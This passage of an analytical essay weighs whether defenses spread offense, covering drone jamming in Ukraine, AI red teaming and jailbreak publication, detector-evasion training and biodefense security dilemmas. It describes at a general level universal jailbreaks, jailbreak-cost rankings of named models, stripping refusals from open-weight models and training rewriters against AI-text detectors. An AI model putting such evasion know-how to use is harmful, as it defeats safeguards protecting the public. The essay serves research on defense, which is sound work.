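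Developers can slow copying somewhat. Opponents can copy a captured drone's hardware within weeks, according to CSIS, but encrypted software takes them much longer. One widely used guidance system needs a PIN before each mission, so a captured drone won't lock onto targets. Interceptors are also harder to copy because they usually fly over the defender's own territory, where the defender collects the wreckage.

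#### AeroScope

A drone detector can do harm even if no one adapts to it. DJI, the Chinese company that makes the most popular small drones, sold a device called AeroScope to police forces and airports. AeroScope reads a signal that DJI's drones broadcast, which includes the positions of the drone and its pilot. In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, accused Russia of using AeroScope to locate Ukrainian drone pilots and direct fire at them. DJI soon suspended sales in both countries.

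AeroScope shows where a drone's pilot is, which helps an airport stop a nuisance flight and, without any change to the system, helps an army target the pilot. The people who built the broadcast into every drone presumably did not have artillery targeting in mind.

How much Russia gained from AeroScope is uncertain. Its forces were already finding targets by locating radio transmitters, and Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report that its artillery sometimes fired quickly in 2022 when it had their locations. AeroScope would have made DJI drones in particular easier to locate. Programmers responded with software that switches off the drone's broadcast, which protects soldiers but also lets anyone else fly a DJI drone near an airport without AeroScope detecting it. Makers of faked video can respond to AI detectors in a similar way.

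#### Criminals

Press reports in 2025 said that people linked to Mexican and Colombian cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteers to learn to fly FPV drones. The reports describe suspicions and investigations, and do not establish how many people went or what they did afterward. Even if they are accurate, the volunteers learned from attack units, and that training would have existed without Ukraine's jammers. Mexican cartels were also dropping explosives from drones before 2022. The reports are therefore evidence that the war spreads drone skills, but they provide very little evidence about the effect of countermeasures.

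The better reason to worry about criminals is that adaptations to jamming spread beyond the battlefield. Skydio designed its improved drone mainly for commercial customers and public safety agencies, who now have a drone that resists jamming. AI guidance modules cost $50 to $100, work on most common FPV drones and can cut a new operator's training to between half an hour and a day. A gang could use these modules to get past a prison's jammer, even if it had never faced a military one. Jamming in Ukraine could have given people elsewhere this capability sooner than they would otherwise have had it, although no case of a gang using the modules this way is well documented.

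### What the countermeasures saved

But these defenses also stopped attacks. If jamming stopped half of all FPV drones, a side that gave it up to avoid provoking better drones would immediately have taken twice as many hits.

The hit rates in the earlier calculation also show roughly when adaptation wipes out the gain from jamming. If a share s of drones has AI guidance, the average hit rate under jamming is 15 + 60s percent. Until s reaches a quarter, that is below the 30 percent that unguided drones would achieve without jamming. In 2024, when about half a percent of Ukraine's drones had guidance, Russia's jammers still prevented nearly half of the hits. Beyond a quarter, the attacker does better than if neither side had ever used jamming or guidance. Jamming has then left the defender worse off only to the extent that the attacker would not have had guidance by that time anyway. The defender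 can't undo the loss by switching off the jammers, because guided drones will keep coming.

Fiber-optic drones are less of a setback for the defender. The cable protects the link from jamming but doesn't make the pilot more accurate, so it roughly restores the hit rate from before jamming, and the drone has to carry a spool.

Jamming made successful drone strikes more expensive for a while, but guidance has since made them cheaper than they were before jamming. Although each drone now costs more, CSIS reports that a guided attack can often achieve its objective with one or two drones, where an unguided attack needed eight or nine.

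The result is different for long-range drones. If Ukraine stopped 95 percent of the 7,500 drones Russia launched in May, about 375 got through. If it stopped 55 percent of the 1,500 jets launched in July, the rate it had reached by late September, 675 got through. Russia would then have got more drones through with a fifth of the launches, which is a serious setback for Ukraine. But jets are more complex to build, and Russia would presumably have preferred to keep making the simple drones. If Ukraine had had no interceptor drones and its other defenses had stopped 80 percent of May's launches, 1,500 drones would have got through that month, and Russia would not have needed jets. Interceptors made Russia's attacks less frequent and more expensive for a few months, and they may still be doing so.

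Russia has also countered jammers by attacking them first, which did not require better drones. Its drone unit Rubicon hunts Ukrainian jammers, radars and drone crews, and Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a report that it destroyed 70 percent of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. Once the jammers have to move back from the front, ordinary drones get through again.

Jamming still works against weapons that haven't adapted. It plays a significant role in Russia's defense against the satellite-guided rockets that Ukraine fires near the front, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Jamming also forces attackers to keep paying for adaptations. If Ukraine turned its jammers off, Russia could go back to four-element antennas and spend the savings on more bombs.

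Much of the damage from the jets came from surprise, which Ukraine could have avoided. The army's commander in chief warned on June 4 that Russia planned to make jets half of its strike drones, and Russia had been testing them for about two years by then. Harasym and colleagues blame the political and military leadership for failing to prepare. An army that expects its countermeasure to become less effective can start on the next one while the first still works. Ukraine began developing its new interceptors for jets when the jets were already hitting Kyiv.

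## Do AI red teaming and detection tools teach evasion?

Detection tools may teach evasion faster than drone jammers do. Someone who wants faked text to pass a public detector can run the detector at home and change the text until it passes, while an army has to risk drones to find out whether they can fly through a new jammer. Red teaming of AI models raises a related worry, because a record of successful attacks can serve as instructions for misuse.

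Red teams try to make a model do things that its developer has trained it to refuse. A technique that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, such as biology.

### What red teaming produces, and who sees it

The most basic product of red teaming is a collection of prompts that worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Gray Swan ran a month-long public contest in March and April 2025 to break 22 language models. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, about one in 29. Prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per success, so working attacks were cheap to collect, although some contestants probably took part for fun or reputation.

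Red teams also write programs that attack automatically. *garak* (2024) describes one that sends large numbers of attacks to a model and checks the answers for signs of success, partly by searching for telltale words. Its developers concede that these searches catch only problems somebody has already seen. Anyone can download the tool, but it mostly repeats attacks already in circulation, so it offers someone misusing it convenience more than new knowledge.

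Red teaming also produces test sets, which are lists of harmful requests for comparing models, and reports on what the testers found. Researchers publish many test sets so that others can check their results. They are more selective about publishing attacks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a red-team leader describes finding attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, reporting them to the companies and working with them on fixes. His employer, the research nonprofit FAR.AI, also publicly ranks models by what it costs to defeat their safeguards. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its technical report includes excerpts from real jailbreaks, but the testers held some attacks back. UK AISI has published more. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

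How much a published jailbreak helps misusers depends on where the model runs. If the developer hosts the model, one repair stops the attack everywhere. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot repair copies that have already been downloaded, so publishing an attack on such a model can only help misusers.

### More attack papers than defense papers

Reviews of AI security research cite more papers on attacks than on defenses. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the works cited in 16 reviews by their main contribution, checking the abstract when the title and context were unclear. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang could make a similar calculation for 15 of 21 other surveys, on subjects such as deepfakes and language models, and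 their average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

The overall ratio of attack papers to defense papers depends heavily on which reviews are counted. One review, about attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see, cites 172 attack papers and five defense papers. Another, about defenses with mathematical guarantees, cites 162 defense papers and 19 attack papers. With duplicates included, the 16 lists give a ratio of 1.4, which falls to 1.1 without the first review and rises to 1.9 without the second. Attack papers outnumber defense papers in all three ratios, but the exact figure means little. Zhang adds that reviews reflect how their authors see the field, which may differ from what the field produces.

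Zhang attributes the gap mainly to incentives. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions, while reviewers expect a defense to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Companies also have reasons to keep their defenses private. If Zhang is right, more defenses exist than the literature shows, and misusers could use fewer of the published attacks than it suggests, because some work only in conditions that real systems seldom meet.

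Even so, Zhang does not want less attack research. Attack papers show defenders which threats to prepare for, and sometimes that a threat is weaker than people thought, as happened with techniques for reconstructing private training data. Zhang objects that researchers keep publishing attacks in areas that were mapped years ago, where better protection would be worth more.

Those repeat attacks are also the hardest to justify given the risk of proliferation, because defenders learn little from them. But misusers may learn little too, if the older published attacks still work.

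### What misusers use

Researchers can read misusers' prompts to see what they learn from all this. In January 2025 Google reported on attackers' use of its Gemini model. According to Computer Weekly, Google described a "handful" of cases in which attackers tried publicly known jailbreak prompts, including a state-backed group that had copied them in. The prompts failed, according to TechTarget, and Google saw no original or persistent attempts.

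Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026) draws on prompt logs that attackers left on computers. None of the attackers used a sophisticated technique, and the models mostly complied anyway. Talos saw only the logs that nobody had deleted, so careful attackers may be missing from its sample. But a research paper on jailbreaking would have been of little use to the attackers in the sample.

One attacker in the logs gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored one, which did the work without refusing. Safety research has its clearest responsibility here, since people reused a safety finding to strip the safeguards from open-weight models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing up to late 2025, says that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. The safety finding therefore probably saved misusers some effort, but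 it was not their only way to get an uncensored model.

Attackers have also used AI to draw on other defensive material. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers experimenting with an add-on for an AI coding assistant that condenses more than 85,000 real software flaws. The Chinese platform WooYun collected them between 2010 and 2016 from researchers who reported flaws in other organizations' systems. One of the operators in Talos's logs, apparently a French speaker, used AI to gather public research on a recent flaw and expand published exploit code into a tool for stealing credentials. In both cases, as with ARTEX, the defenders' work that reached attackers came from ordinary software security rather than AI red teaming.

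The way people jailbreak models may be changing. Google reported in February 2026 that underground sellers were offering "jailbreak" services built on commercial models and open-source components, so buyers do not need to know any technique. Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* says that misusers are moving from copying prompts to doing their own repeated testing. Bitsight sells security services, and its claim is hard to reconcile with the simple methods in Talos's logs, unless only a minority of misusers has made this change.

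Misusers would have more reason to read red-teaming research if safeguards improved. While simple requests work, a published attack on a well-defended model saves them no effort. Once simple requests stop working, a paper may be the easiest place to find an attack that does. The lack of evidence that misusers borrow from red-team papers is therefore partly a result of weak safeguards, and may change as safeguards improve.

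### How a detector can train its opponent

Detectors can spread evasion even if nobody publishes an attack. A detector of AI-written text gives each passage a score, such as a 90 percent chance that a machine wrote it. Someone can train another program to rewrite text, using low scores as a reward. The program writes several versions of a passage, and the training makes it more likely to write versions like those that scored low. A second reward, for keeping the original meaning, stops the program from producing nonsense that happens to pass. After enough rounds, the detector fails on most of what the program writes.

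Training AI to fool a detector is older than today's chatbots. From 2014, many image generators learned by competing with a built-in detector trained to tell their pictures from photographs, and some of the best-known early deepfakes came from generators of this type. Recent researchers train models against finished detectors. *AuthorMist* (2025) did this for text, and *StealthRL* (2026) trained a small open model against two text detectors at once.

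Most studies report how far the detector's performance falls. A common measure is the chance that the detector ranks a random machine-made item as more suspicious than a random human-made one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, took an image detector that scored 0.95. With full access to it, they reduced its score to 0.0005, so it nearly always rated the fake as more genuine than the real picture.

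Results for text detectors vary a good deal. *Humanizing the Machine* (2024) reports that the score of one leading detector, Fast-DetectGPT, fell from 0.83 to 0.33 on text from the Mixtral model, but only from 0.997 to 0.984 on text from Llama 2. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) found that detectors lost between 5 and 35 percentage points on average after researchers retrained the models that wrote the text. Text from Google's Gemma was harder for the detectors than text from Meta's Llama but easier for human readers to recognize, which suggests that evading a detector and fooling a person are different skills.

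These before-and-after numbers show that detectors fail, but not that the programs learned evasion from the detector. A program might escape detection just by learning to write more like a person. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) tested this by training a rewriting program with and without a detector's score as a reward. At a strong rewriting setting, 94.6 percent of the texts escaped detection with the reward and 92.4 percent without it. The reward mainly affected quality, since the program trained without it wrote less fluent text that strayed slightly further from the original meaning.

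If that result holds for other detectors, publishing one helps forgers polish their writing but does little else for them. This is a single study, though, and its rewriting program may already have been so good that the detector could improve it only slightly. The result could differ with a weaker program or a detector that looks for something other than unnatural style.

Deepfake detectors also get worse without anyone training against them. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) ran the best open-source detectors on faked video, audio and images that were circulating online in 2024. The detectors scored 50 percent lower on video, 48 percent lower on audio and 45 percent lower on images than they had on older test sets. Most of the people who made those fakes were probably just using newer generators and had never heard of the detectors.

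### Does a private detector last longer?

Keeping the detector secret helps somewhat. When Carlini and Farid attacked the same image detector without any access to it, its score fell from 0.95 to 0.22. This was a smaller drop than with full access, but the detector still did worse than random guessing.

A secret detector can fail because it resembles public ones. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024) points out that many detectors are trained on the same widely used collections of text, which makes them easy to attack, and that access to a detector's training texts and its rankings makes evasion easier still. An attacker can therefore build a rough copy of a secret detector and practice on the copy. Selling a detector as an online service also exposes it, because anyone who can submit text and see its score can use the scores to train a model to evade detection. The seller can limit submissions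 or report only "likely" or "unlikely", which slows this training but also gives honest customers less information.

Chandra and colleagues also found that commercial detectors did better than open-source ones, though not as well as human forensic analysts. Secrecy may explain only part of the commercial advantage, because companies can afford to retrain their detectors on recent fakes. Open-source detectors also improved when Chandra and colleagues retrained them on part of their new collection, so frequent updates may matter more than secrecy.

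Secrecy also harms the people a detector accuses. A student whose essay a private detector flags can't examine how the detector works or how often it is wrong, and neither can an outside researcher unless the company cooperates.

One defense gives forgers much less to train on. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed that a company keep a record of everything its model writes and compare suspicious text with the record. Rewriting had cut the detection rate of the detector DetectGPT from 70.3 percent to 4.6 percent, but a search of the records still found 80 to 97 percent of the rewritten passages. Both methods wrongly flagged 1 percent of human text. To escape the search, a forger has to move away from the original text, and learning about the method doesn't teach him how to do that while keeping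 the meaning. But the company has to store its users' conversations, and the method can't detect text from an open-weight model that somebody runs at home.

### Testing for dangerous knowledge in public

Test sets create a more direct conflict. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers need questions about making weapons, but a public list of good questions with correct answers would be dangerous. AI companies and governments mostly keep such tests private, so outside researchers can't use them to develop ways of removing weapons knowledge from a model.

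Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem with *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as background that a weapon maker would need first, and the researchers removed sensitive material before release. They reasoned that a model that knows this related material well probably knows the dangerous material too, and that making a model forget the related material will probably make it forget the dangerous material. They also published a method for making models forget and tested it on the benchmark.

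Critics have doubted both the multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and the claim that models can be made to forget that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, set aside about a third of the biology questions because a model could often answer them from clues in the answer choices, without knowing any biology. Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the abilities that models had supposedly lost. A multiple-choice test also measures little of the tacit knowledge that Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley consider the main barrier to biological weapons. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model could help a novice, but a very low score on questions without clues is better evidence that it could not.

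These critics object that the benchmark measures poorly, not that it leaks dangerous information. The strongest worry about leakage is that the questions show readers which topics experts consider dangerous, but this probably gives attackers little help. The topics are broad, textbooks cover much of the material, and anyone able to act on the hint would probably know it already. Using proxy questions makes the benchmark safer but less accurate, and only people who hold the truly dangerous questions can check how much less.

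The public questions have already been useful for defense. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text on biological threats out of their training data, trained models from scratch on the rest, and used the benchmark to show that the models had learned little about the subject. The filtered models were also much more resistant to later attempts to teach them the subject than models that had undergone other treatments. This resistance matters because open-weight models have few other defenses. UK AISI says the evidence for such filtering is early and that it is unclear how well it will work in practice.

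### What defenders gained

AISI's tests are the best evidence that safeguards have improved. Its experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, but the work became harder. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading model, while experts needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak another released six months later.

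Part of that difference arose because the expert broke the older model with a flaw that was already public but had to invent a new attack for the newer one. Inventing an attack on the older model too would have taken longer and made the ratio smaller. The comparison therefore also shows roughly how much work a public jailbreak can save a misuser when the developer has not yet fixed the flaw.

The improvement was uneven. Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, and AISI often found it much easier to get harmful answers on others. AISI also found that models' general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in their resistance to attack. More capable models aren't automatically safer, so the progress has to come from developers' work. AISI credits additional layers of protection, including monitors that check conversations as they happen, and greater effort to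 find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. Red teams supply these jailbreaks, though nobody has measured how much red teams contributed to the 40-fold gain.

FAR.AI's July 2026 ranking shows how far developers had diverged. Its testers broke known jailbreaks into components, recombined them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

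| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for all fields, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

Some of the successful attacks used components from public forums and code repositories that, according to FAR.AI, a person could find in about 15 minutes. This is evidence that public attack material is useful, though the users were testers. The same material failed against the two strongest models, and other developers already had working defenses against every class of attack that succeeded. As with software patches, some companies have adopted the defenses and others have not, but here one company's delay exposes everyone, because a misuser can choose which model to ask.

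The dollar figures are rough. They assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and little skill, and for some models, expert attackers found ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI had also worked with both of the top-ranked companies on fixing attacks, so their models may have done well partly because the companies had already repaired the kinds of flaw FAR.AI looks for. That would bias the ranking in their favor, but it would also be an example of red teaming working as intended.

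Strong safeguards on the leading models can only delay misuse. AISI estimated in late 2025 that open models, which anyone can run without safeguards, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Someone shut out of the leading models would therefore wait about that long for the same abilities, or less if a closed model with weak safeguards caught up sooner. AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer because defenders can use it to prepare before misusers have the capability. A few months can be enough if defenders are ready to act, as the quick repair of DNA screening showed.

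## Do rival states treat defensive research as preparation for attack?

In a security dilemma, a rival government may start or enlarge a weapons program after merely hearing about defensive research, whereas a misuser must obtain a jailbreak to benefit from it.

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how one state's defenses can look like preparation for attack even when both states want peace. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open. But the same navy could seize German colonies and trade, so Germany had grounds to fear it whatever the British intended. The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

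| | Attack is easier | Defense is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | "Doubly dangerous": arms races are likely, and each side has reason to strike first | The dilemma exists, but both sides may still be able to feel safe |
| Preparations look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, and others get some warning of it | "Doubly stable" |

A state that relies mostly on forts is not much of a threat, because forts can't cross a border. Another of Jervis's examples closely resembles threat assessment in biology. During the Cold War, each superpower felt safer if it could hide nuclear missiles on submarines. To be confident that its submarines were well hidden, it had to study how to hunt submarines, and that knowledge could also help it destroy the other side's.

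Malet and Rogers, in *Biological Weapons and Security Dilemmas*, think biology belongs in the most dangerous category of Jervis's scheme, because a scientist who wants to make a vaccine needs the germ, and one who wants to know how a germ might resist drugs may have to make a resistant one. That overlap between defense and offense exists in threat assessment but not in air filters, and vaccines fall in between. According to Enemark, the US military reportedly feared an anthrax attack in the 1991 Gulf War partly because captured Iraqi soldiers had antibodies against anthrax. An army that plans to spread a disease has to protect its own troops first. Iraq later admitted that it had filled bombs with anthrax, so the suspicion was correct. But the United States vaccinated many of its own troops for the same war, and they would have had similar antibodies.

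A software patch doesn't alarm foreign governments, but a laboratory that collects working exploits is harder for them to judge, because they can't see whether the staff intend to fix the flaws or use them.

### Jefferson, Clear Vision and Bacchus

On September 4, 2001, The New York Times revealed three secret American projects that an outsider could easily have taken for weapons work:

- In Clear Vision, a contractor for the CIA built small bombs to a Soviet design and tested how they would scatter germs, using harmless bacteria.
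- In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency used commercially available equipment to build a small production plant, to learn whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. The plant made about two pounds of harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax.
- In Jefferson, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency set out to reproduce an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had modified, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

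The George W. Bush administration said that all three were legal because their purpose was defensive. The dispute was over Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning these weapons. Its first clause prohibits states from developing or keeping germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, so purpose matters. The second clause bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" and has no exception for protective work, so critics read it as unconditional.

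Enemark compares the second clause to a rule about rifles, since a rifle used to stir paint was still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, the treaty's chief American negotiator, said its drafters never meant to let countries build delivery devices for defense. Otherwise any country could have built the components of an entire weapon and called them protective. Before the Clear Vision tests began, some government officials held that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb", while others thought the project was legal if it had no offensive intent.

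The critics have the better case on Clear Vision. The government's lawyers could argue that the copy was designed for wind-tunnel testing, but that argument would let a state copy any weapon. American law, unlike the treaty, exempts delivery systems built for peaceful purposes, which Enemark thinks may have misled officials. Bacchus is harder to judge, because the plant could have made anthrax but never did. Jefferson comes closest to being legal, because Russian scientists had already made the strain and described it in a 1997 paper, and the project was to make no more than a gram.

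The secrecy probably did more damage than the experiments. In 1986, treaty members had agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their biological defense programs. The United States had presented its own declarations as a model, but they left out all three projects. Tucker thinks Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of breaking the treaty if Iran had secretly done the same work. Enemark gives some support for this, noting that in 2005 the State Department said China maintained parts of an offensive program and cited research on airborne bacteria that Chinese military scientists had published openly.

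According to Tucker, the administration seemed to imply in defending the omissions that the declarations covered only the Defense Department. That would excuse omitting Clear Vision but not the other two projects, which Pentagon agencies ran. A few weeks before the story appeared, the United States had also rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the treaty. Inspections would have offered a way to catch real weapons programs, but the United States objected partly because they might also have exposed its secret threat assessment research.

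### Has any state built weapons in response?

Tucker, Enemark, and Malet and Rogers all warned that American biodefense could lead rivals to build weapons. Rivals' suspicion is easy to document, but it is much harder to show that a rival built weapons in response, because a state with a secret program does not explain why it started one. The best evidence comes from the Soviet Union.

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program. The United States destroyed its stockpile and kept only a defensive program, which by Tucker's account it ran fairly openly for two decades after ratifying the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and in 1973 set up Biopreparat, a network that posed as a drug company while developing biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote in his memoir that "we didn't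 believe a word of Nixon's announcement". He and his colleagues thought the Americans had only become better at hiding their work.

Alibek's account is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders thought in 1969, because he was 19 then and had no part in the program. The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since the 1920s, so American defensive research can't have started the program. At most, Soviet disbelief helped the program's supporters win money to expand it, and they had other motives. Some of the generals who ran it later resisted orders from Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin to close it.

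Alibek's account of a 1991 tour separates fear from pretext better than his remark about Nixon. That December he joined a Soviet delegation that visited former American weapons sites. By his account, he saw that the program had ended years before, but his superiors, no longer reacting to evidence, still wanted a report saying that it existed. Some of the earlier suspicion may have been sincere, though not necessarily because of biodefense. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that US intelligence had fed Moscow false hints of secret biological weapons work.

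There is no comparable account of a state starting a program because of the three projects or the spending after 2001. This is weak reassurance, because the world learned the extent of Biopreparat only from defectors and after the Soviet collapse.

#### Russia's charges about Ukraine

In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The Pentagon had paid for work in those laboratories since 2005, mainly to secure dangerous pathogens and detect outbreaks. Russian officials claimed that scientists there were studying how migratory birds could carry disease into Russia. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine.

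Russia then tried the treaty's procedures. It called a formal meeting of the treaty's members, which ended in September without agreement, and asked the Security Council to order an investigation. On November 2, Russia and China voted for the investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained.

The charges look much more like pretext than fear. Russia made them when it needed reasons for a war it had already started, and it had made similar accusations about an American-funded laboratory in Georgia in 2018. In the 1980s Soviet intelligence spread the story that American military scientists created AIDS, while the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons program in the world. There is also no public sign that the Ukrainian laboratories changed Russia's own biological work, and the US State Department had already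 said in 2021 that Russia had an offensive program.

Some Russian officials may still have believed the charges, and a pretext can do harm even if nobody in the government believes it. The laboratories existed, the Pentagon paid for them, and they handled dangerous germs, which made the accusation more persuasive abroad than a pure invention would have been.

### Breaking in to get a warning

In computer security, defenders sometimes break into foreign networks to learn what attackers are planning. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) applies Jervis's argument to this practice. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), describe how the agency got into computers used by Chinese hackers who were attacking American government networks. What it learned about their tools and future targets helped the defenders. But a Chinese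 official who discovered the intrusion would have seen only that the NSA was inside a Chinese network.

An intruder who can read files can often also delete them, and a serious attack may need months of quiet access beforehand. Buchanan therefore expects a state that finds an intruder to assume the worst, even if the intruder only wanted early warning of an attack. The usual ways to ease Jervis's security dilemma work poorly because the same access serves both defense and attack, and outsiders cannot inspect it.

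American officials have themselves treated access used for spying as a possible means of attack. In 2020, investigators found that Russian spies had hidden a backdoor in SolarWinds software updates. The spies are known to have used it only for espionage. When the United States imposed sanctions in 2021, the White House also cited their ability to "potentially disrupt" more than 16,000 computer systems.

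Sanctions are a real response, but they don't spread the means of attack. Buchanan's case that defensive research spreads them is weaker, because large states want hackers for ordinary spying and would have trained them anyway. His evidence is also mostly American, since the Snowden documents exposed American operations much more than those of rival states. A state that hears of a defensive intrusion may expand its hacking units sooner or point them at different targets, but nobody outside its government can easily measure either effect.

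### Reactions to restricted AI models

*Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports a June 2026 speech by Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given to selected organizations for defensive work. Zhou called it a "cyber nuclear weapon". He said American organizations could use it to scan Chinese systems for flaws, while Chinese firms could not even look at it. He wanted a Chinese equivalent as a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability".

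Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo with much the same reasoning about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The author compared the results if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. He recommended building and never mentioned that neither side might build.

360 presented its own tool on the day of the speech. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the company called it a domestic answer to the American model. According to TMTPost's *周鸿祎：AI对网络安全形成降维打击，360发布“中国版Mythos”* (2026), the tool had found 3,432 flaws, and regulators had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3 percent. 360 offered it first to operators of critical infrastructure and makers of Chinese technology, much as Anthropic had chosen its own partners.

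It is doubtful that Mythos prompted 360 to build the tool, because Anthropic had announced the model less than three months earlier and 360 had probably started work before then. Zhou also sells security products, and alarm helps sell them. The American program gave him a strong argument for the tool and may have brought it more money and attention.

The Chinese government's first known step was to meet with the technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to the companies' models, as Zafar (2026) reports in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*. If China extended such limits to firms like DeepSeek, whose cheap models drove many of the ARTEX attacks, its response to an American defensive program would slow the spread of attack tools.

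In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an official journal as signs of a serious risk to the country's infrastructure. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, notes that Chen gave no example of an attack. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen also said nothing about China's own hacking.

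There is some reason to think the fear is real. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the most advanced models could change cyber operations within months, which matches Chen's technical point. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Chinese officials had also worried in private that Mythos could become an offensive weapon. Private worry is better evidence of real fear than a published article, although officials who expected a summit with President Trump may have wanted reporters to hear about it.

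Rivals' worry may also be well founded. In June the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*СМИ*, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the NSA deploy Mythos. Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, said the NSA was secretly testing it on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks, a claim with much less support. If either report is right, an intelligence agency was already using the model alongside its defensive users, and rivals had good reason to doubt its stated purpose.

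Yet Chen also had self-interested reasons to give the warning. He criticized export controls and closed models in the same article, and China wants both American chips and foreign customers for its open models. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) shows how self-interest and suspicion mix. The CEO of Anthropic, which decides who may use Mythos, had just urged Washington to hold back Chinese AI. Chinese officials could exploit this as a grievance, but it also gave them a fair reason to doubt the company's goodwill.

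China had skilled state hackers long before 2026, so American defensive models could at most have sped up its hacking efforts or increased their funding. A smaller state without a hacking program would be a better test of whether restricted models make rivals start one, but nobody has documented such a case.

### Reassuring rivals without informing terrorists

Tucker wanted the United States to declare all its biodefense projects, including secret ones, but leave out technical details that could help an attacker. Enemark cites a similar proposal from a group of nongovernmental organizations that would let governments keep results confidential but require them to disclose the type and location of the work. Declaring projects this way removes much of the conflict between reassuring rivals and keeping terrorists ignorant. A declaration that American scientists were testing a copy of a Soviet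 bomb would have told other governments what they needed to know without explaining how to build one.

Some conflict remains, because announcing a test of whether a vaccine works against a particular strain amounts to admitting that it might not. Talking about a threat can also draw attention to it. Malet and Rogers quote Ayman al-Zawahiri, a co-founder of Al Qaeda, who wrote that his group became aware of biological weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by worrying aloud about how easily people could make them. Al Qaeda apparently never managed to build one, so in that case the warnings led to interest and effort but not an attack.

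Declarations also depend on trust, because a list can't prove that nothing is missing from it. Few members file them, and many filings are poor. Some measures that prevent theft also make trust harder to build. According to Tucker, tighter controls on laboratories after 2001 made American research less visible to outsiders just when visibility mattered most.

Joint research lets foreign scientists see the work for themselves. Tucker suggested starting with NATO allies, but they are not the states that need reassuring. Russia would have been a more useful partner. If it had not refused to share the modified anthrax strain, the Americans would not have needed to make their own for Project Jefferson. But cooperation can also lead to accusations, as it did when Russia based its charges about the Ukrainian laboratories on a cooperative program.

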